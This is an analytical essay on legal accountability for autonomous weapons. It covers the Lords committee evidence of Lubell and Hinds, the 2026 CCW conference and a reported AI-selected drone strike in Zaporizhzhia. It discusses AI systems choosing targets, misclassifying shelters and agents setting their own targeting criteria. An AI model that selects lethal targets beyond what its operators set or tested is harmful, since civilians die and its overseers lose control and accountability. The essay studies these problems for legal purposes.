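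Lubell's starting point with any new technology is to avoid calling for new law unless it is imperative. Treaties take years to negotiate, and a state that says the current rules are insufficient is "effectively admitting to a legal lacuna", or gap, which it or others could exploit in the meantime.

Lubell also doubted that a treaty would help much. Britain, the United States and other states had circulated draft articles a few weeks before the hearing, and Lubell expected any eventual instrument to be just as general. It would call for human control and accountability without explaining what they meant for an intelligence analyst or the operator of a swarm. Armies would still need the detailed guidance they lack now, so Lubell wanted experts to start on it.

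Lord Browne was not persuaded. Parliament was then spending months on the Online Safety Bill, trying to catch up with technologies it had let into people's lives unregulated, and he did not want to repeat the mistake with weapons. On concealing gaps in the law, he said that hostile actors already know where they are. Lubell answered that existing prohibitions cover most of the dangers people raise, including the futuristic ones.

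Hinds agreed with more of Lubell's case than the dispute suggests. The ICRC accepts that existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and it rarely calls for new ones, for the reason Lubell gave. It made an exception for autonomous weapons because nearly ten years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had shown that states disagree about what the existing rules require. Asking the same states to restate those rules could produce the least protective wording they would all accept, so the ICRC preferred a specific, codified agreement.

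Developments since 2019 offer some support to both sides. That year the CCW parties adopted 11 guiding principles by consensus. Under the principles, interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law and may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Lubell had expected general language of this kind. But in 2020, according to Shany and Shereshevsky, nine states including Germany, Brazil and Austria stressed the importance of human involvement, while the United States left open the use of fully autonomous weapons without an operator's express intention to strike a particular target. Guidance cannot easily settle such a disagreement, because whoever drafts it would first have to choose a side.

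The ICRC's warning about weak wording also applies to treaties, at least where every state has a veto. The ICRC's best answer is that a treaty can succeed without every state. Hinds pointed out that the ban on anti-personnel mines has been effective although some states never joined, and that widely accepted treaty rules can develop into customary law, which binds other states as well. The CCW had also produced a protocol against blinding lasers. Lubell was less hopeful about these precedents. Poison gas was easier to ban because people found it abhorrent, whereas armed forces resist giving up a technology they consider especially useful. Lubell expected states to regulate particular uses at most.

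Lubell's argument is a stronger case for armies writing detailed instructions for their own analysts now than for opposing a treaty. An army could write those instructions while its government negotiates a treaty, and a government can ask for additional rules while insisting, as the ICRC does, that the present ones already apply.

### The 2026 Review Conference

In March 2023 Lubell told the committee that a new binding instrument was "not particularly likely" to come out of the CCW, though other forums might take up the subject. The ICRC kept pressing for one, and in August 2026 it published a working paper on the critical elements of such an instrument (ICRC, 2026). By the middle of the CCW's Review Conference that November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

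The conference ran past its deadline and ended on 21 November without a treaty. Its 128 parties, which can act only by consensus, agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some states had rejected the word "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. Campaigners called the mandate watered down.

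Lubell's forecast has therefore held for more than three and a half years, and the reluctance of states that have the technology fits his explanation. The forecast could still prove wrong if the two years of work produce a binding text. Julien Thoni, the conference president, told AFP that the process should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. Establishing which weapons IHL forbids is close to the clarification of existing law that Lubell asked for, and the division between forbidden and regulated weapons follows the structure the ICRC has long proposed.

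## Who answers for an unlawful strike

When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, Lubell thinks an army can work out who is responsible in the same way as for any other weapon. Critics of these weapons often argue that nobody will be responsible. Lubell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in March 2023 that everyone accepts the need for accountability, but that the debate had made the problem look more complicated than it is.

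### Why Lubell calls these systems tools

Lord Houghton had asked whether a person could delegate a decision to a machine and still be liable if the machine chose badly. Lubell objected to the word "delegate" by distinguishing narrow AI, which performs a particular task people created it for, from general AI, which would set its own tasks and pursue them. Lubell said military systems were narrow and therefore tools, so nobody had to work out how to hold a machine accountable, though he allowed that the question might arise in 20 to 50 years.

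If a weapon is a tool, only people and states can be responsible for what it does. That doesn't show that anyone is guilty in a particular case, because tools also fail when everyone has used them properly. Lubell therefore described what should happen after a strike that looks like a violation:

1. The army investigates, as it is obliged to.
2. It examines how the commander used the weapon. A commander who meant to harm civilians, or who knowingly broke the operating instructions, is responsible.
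3. If the commander followed the instructions and meant no harm, investigators look for a mechanical fault. Lubell remarked that people go straight to the algorithms when the cause could be a loose wire.
4. They then examine the software, in case its design was faulty or it met something it had never encountered.
5. If they still cannot explain the failure, the army takes the weapon out of use.
6. Anyone who keeps using it, knowing that it malfunctions and that nobody knows why, is responsible for doing so.

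Lubell said that black boxes were a problem mainly with neural networks and deep learning. That is still a large category, since software that recognizes objects in images usually relies on neural networks.

Lubell had already worked in detail on the first step, investigation, when he co-wrote the Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL* (2019). They came out of a five-year project that the academy began in 2014 and the ICRC joined in 2017. International law gave little guidance on how to investigate in wartime, and state practice varied widely. Under the guidelines, forces record their operations, preserve evidence and report incidents up the chain of command. After an initial assessment, a suspected war crime leads to a criminal investigation, while other possible violations can be handled by an administrative one. Both kinds of investigation should be independent,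 impartial, thorough and prompt.

An administrative investigation suits the middle of Lubell's sequence because it can identify a flaw in equipment or training without finding a culprit. With an autonomous weapon, investigators would also need the software version, the target profile and any sensor recordings. Those recordings may be lost unless the weapon transmitted them before it exploded.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

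On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at or near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. By that evening officials had reported two dead and nine injured, according to Шподарева (2026) in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, and the head of the regional administration said the drone had hit the station's grounds. The toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks after the strike, *The New York Times* reported that the drone had been choosing its own target. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

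The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes the newspaper's account. Operators directed the drone toward a specific gas station, and on the final stretch it selected its own target. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there.

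The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting radio signals. Inside, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers holding images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of targets the drones would attack. Reporters photographed these minicomputers in the wreckage of two drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

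Nvidia confirmed that the hardware in the photographs was its own, but that doesn't establish what software was running on it. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The code would show whether the drone was choosing a target, but the public has only the Ukrainian description of it. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a Russian response.

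If the account is right, investigators might not need to examine the software. A gas station is a civilian object unless it is contributing to military action, for example by fueling army vehicles, and neither outlet reports that this one was. A commander who knew it was an ordinary gas station and sent a drone to attack it would be responsible at Lubell's second step. Intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is a war crime even if the commander didn't choose the victims, and even if the attack misses the object.

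Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the strike as a case that existing law cannot handle well. He asks, "Who intended those deaths?", because the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. But they reportedly also selected the gas station. A pilot who bombs a market doesn't select individual victims either, but would still be blamed for their deaths.

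The case is harder if the station was supplying the Ukrainian army. Attacking it could then have been lawful, provided that the expected civilian harm was not excessive and the attackers took feasible precautions. Investigators would want to know why a commander sent an experimental weapon into a city, and whether its developers had warned that it could fail among buildings. They would also need to find out why it didn't clear this building. The cause could be a damaged wing, out-of-date terrain images or a flaw in the navigation software, none of which has much to do with the weapon's ability to recognize propane tanks.

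They might also find that other drones had failed before. Zakharchenko (2026) reported on the new drones in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* three days before the strike, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing them in the area since May. Lubell's last step would apply if commanders had watched earlier drones fly into buildings and kept launching them over a city, but what the commanders had seen is not public.

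The larger obstacle is that neither side has all the evidence. Ukraine has the site and the wreckage, including a computer that Russia left unencrypted. Russia has the orders, operating instructions and test results, and little reason to share them with Ukraine. Lubell's sequence works best when an army can examine its own weapon after a failure, but armies seldom have access to a place they have just attacked.

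### When nobody intended the result

Hinds raised a more general problem with criminal responsibility, which is that most legal systems require intent, but an AI system that continues to learn may produce a result no human intended. Hinds said this might not even be a malfunction, because the system could be treating the result as an improvement. Responsibility is also hard to trace to programmers, because even narrow AI involves many people who may each see only a small part of the development, and an enemy can deceive a weapon's sensors after they have all finished their work.

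Lubell's sequence deals with the second unexplained failure better than with the first. Once a weapon has killed civilians for reasons nobody can discover, a commander who uses it again does so knowingly. But the first time, the commander may have followed every instruction and investigators may find no fault in anyone's work, in which case nobody would be guilty of a crime.

That can happen with any weapon. If an artillery shell with a hidden flaw falls short and kills a family, the gun crew are not war criminals. Software makes the problem worse because it changes often. An army that installs a new version after each failure could claim that every failure was the first for that version. Lubell's rule would prevent this only if armies treated a failure in one version as a warning about the next.

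Commanders may also know how often a weapon fails without knowing when it will. Suppose tests show that each attack has an independent 1% chance of striking the wrong target. An officer who orders one attack can reasonably expect it to go right, but a general who orders 300 can be about 95% sure that at least one will go wrong. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a person counts as intending a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This seems to describe the general better than the officer.

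A prosecutor would still struggle to convict the general. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and the general doesn't know which of the 300 attacks will fail. One error in 100 might also be a better record than that of human pilots. The error rate is more useful before the attacks, when the general has to decide whether to use the weapon.

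### What state responsibility adds

Lubell reminded the committee that "there is always state responsibility", whatever an investigation finds about individuals. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces. It may have to pay compensation for violations, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. A state therefore cannot escape responsibility for an unlawful attack by showing that many engineers each wrote a little of the code.

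Magdalena Pacholska takes a similar view in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022). Pacholska accepts that military AI can complicate individual responsibility but finds that it creates no unique problem for state responsibility, because a commander still authorizes the weapon's use. The remaining difficulties come from IHL itself, which is unclear about the legal effect of mistakes.

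That uncertainty limits Lubell's "always", because a state is responsible only for breaches, and a strike that kills civilians is not necessarily a breach. If the attack on the Zaporizhzhia station was otherwise lawful and a hidden fault sent the drone into a building, Russia could argue that it had not violated IHL. It may owe reparation for the invasion as a whole under the separate law on the use of force, but the same would be true if an ordinary shell had hit the building. After an unexplained first failure, therefore, neither the individuals nor the state may be liable under IHL.

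Even when a breach is clear, state responsibility does not punish anyone. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, so the victims' families may wait years for compensation or never receive it. A commander who will face no personal consequences also has less reason to be careful. Lubell presented state responsibility as an addition to individual accountability, and it would be a poor replacement.

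Lubell's accountability scheme assumes that weapons are not agents. Pacholska departs from this premise in one case, suggesting that if armies ever field lethal systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, these should be treated as agents of the state, similar to its organs. The state would then answer directly for their conduct.

### Proposals for closing the gap

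Some lawyers would instead extend individual responsibility. Hinds mentioned one proposal to deem particular operators responsible when nobody can trace the intention behind a result. This would guarantee that someone answered for the strike, but an operator might go to prison for a fault that the army's engineers could not find. Hinds left open whether the proposal was fair or whether soldiers would accept it.

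Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, reject strict liability (liability without fault) and want courts to adapt two existing doctrines. The first is command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Scharf and Bazzy would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" and count developers, procurement officers and operators among its possible commanders. Under the second doctrine, a person who knowingly relied on AI in a way that made unlawful outcomes more likely would share responsibility with a "digital co-perpetrator".

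Their main concern is decision-support software, which Lubell's sequence does not handle well. In their opening example, an AI system flags a building as a weapons store because of its size, heat and activity. Missiles destroy it within minutes, but the building was a shelter for displaced families. The commander honestly believed the software, and an investigator looking for a malfunctioning weapon would find none because the missiles worked perfectly. The army could still trace the error to the analysis and withdraw the software. Lubell shares the concern about such software, but described the sequence for cases where "it is a weapons system".

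The idea of a digital subordinate is still awkward, because command responsibility normally depends on a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine has no intentions and cannot be put on trial. A procurement officer who bought the software two years earlier may have had no control over how anyone used it. The doctrine does offer a lower mental threshold, since military commanders can be liable for what they should have known. A court could apply that standard to a commander who ignored signs that the software was unreliable, without calling the software a subordinate. The standard would not help with a first failure that gave no warning.

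Scharf and Bazzy's co-perpetrator proposal is closer to Lubell's last step. Lubell would hold people responsible for continuing to use a weapon they know is malfunctioning. Scharf and Bazzy would also hold responsible people who use a working system carelessly, such as an officer who knows that the software often mistakes shelters for weapons stores and approves its suggestions without checking them. The scope of their proposal depends largely on how much someone must increase the risk of an unlawful outcome to be held responsible, because almost any decision to use force in a city increases that risk somewhat.

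Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander who launches a drone that then kills unforeseeably, where nobody can observe it, is unlikely to be prosecuted. Once jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator, only what people did before the launch remains relevant to liability. He therefore looks beyond individuals and proposes enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

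Company liability would help most where a working court can enforce judgments against a weapon's maker and make it disclose its test records. It would have done little in Zaporizhzhia. Nvidia denies selling the modules in Russia and says it cannot track each one after resale. They are civilian parts costing a few hundred dollars, and suing Nvidia would not hold liable whoever trained the drone to look for propane tanks. New obligations for states would have a similar limit, because they would bind Russia only if it accepted them.

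### General-purpose AI

Lubell said the usual ways of establishing accountability should keep working as long as armies use narrow systems and not ones that set their own tasks. He said that as the technology advanced, armies would have to keep updating their operating instructions and making sure everyone involved understood the risks. Murray likewise expected military AI to remain narrow for the foreseeable future. They were speaking nine days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few people had used an AI model as an agent.

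The reported autonomous weapons still fit Lubell's description. The Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of such launches that "we know everything will be dead" inside the chosen area. A commander who knows this knows enough to be responsible for choosing the area. Launching the swarm over an enemy position might be lawful, but launching it over a village would be a crime, and an investigator could understand that without reading the code.

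General-purpose agents fall between Lubell's two categories, because they are not made for one particular task but do not set their own ultimate goals either. Suppose an intelligence officer asks one to find the enemy's ammunition stores in a town. It might decide to look for trucks that arrive at night, write a program to find them in drone footage, and rank the warehouses they visit. The officer set the task, but the agent chose which signs would mark a warehouse as a target, and an error may come from that choice.

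This makes Lubell's second step in particular harder to apply. A missile's operating instructions state what it is for, so a commander can knowingly break them. The instructions for a general-purpose agent may be a sentence the officer typed that morning, and possibly nobody has tested the agent on that request. If the agent chooses a bad method, the officer has not obviously misused it, and the engineers may not have designed it badly.

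General-purpose AI may already be making it harder to identify a responsible programmer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to a September 2026 *Guardian* briefing on an Anthropic report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not say whether the Zaporizhzhia drone ran that software. When AI writes part of a weapon's code, an investigator has to ask who checked it, and there may be parts that no human programmer ever understood.

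None of this makes the agent legally responsible, and Lubell's claim that people must answer for these systems does not depend on the systems being narrow. But it becomes less certain that commanders know what they are deploying. They may be unable to predict how an agent will carry out a task, but they can know what data it can access, whether it can send a target to a weapon, and who checks its proposals first. A commander can still reasonably claim to understand an agent that can only suggest warehouses to an analyst who has time to examine them. If the agent can also launch the drones, the commander needs evidence of how it behaves across the whole range of tasks it might set itself, which is far harder to get than test results for a propane-tank detector.
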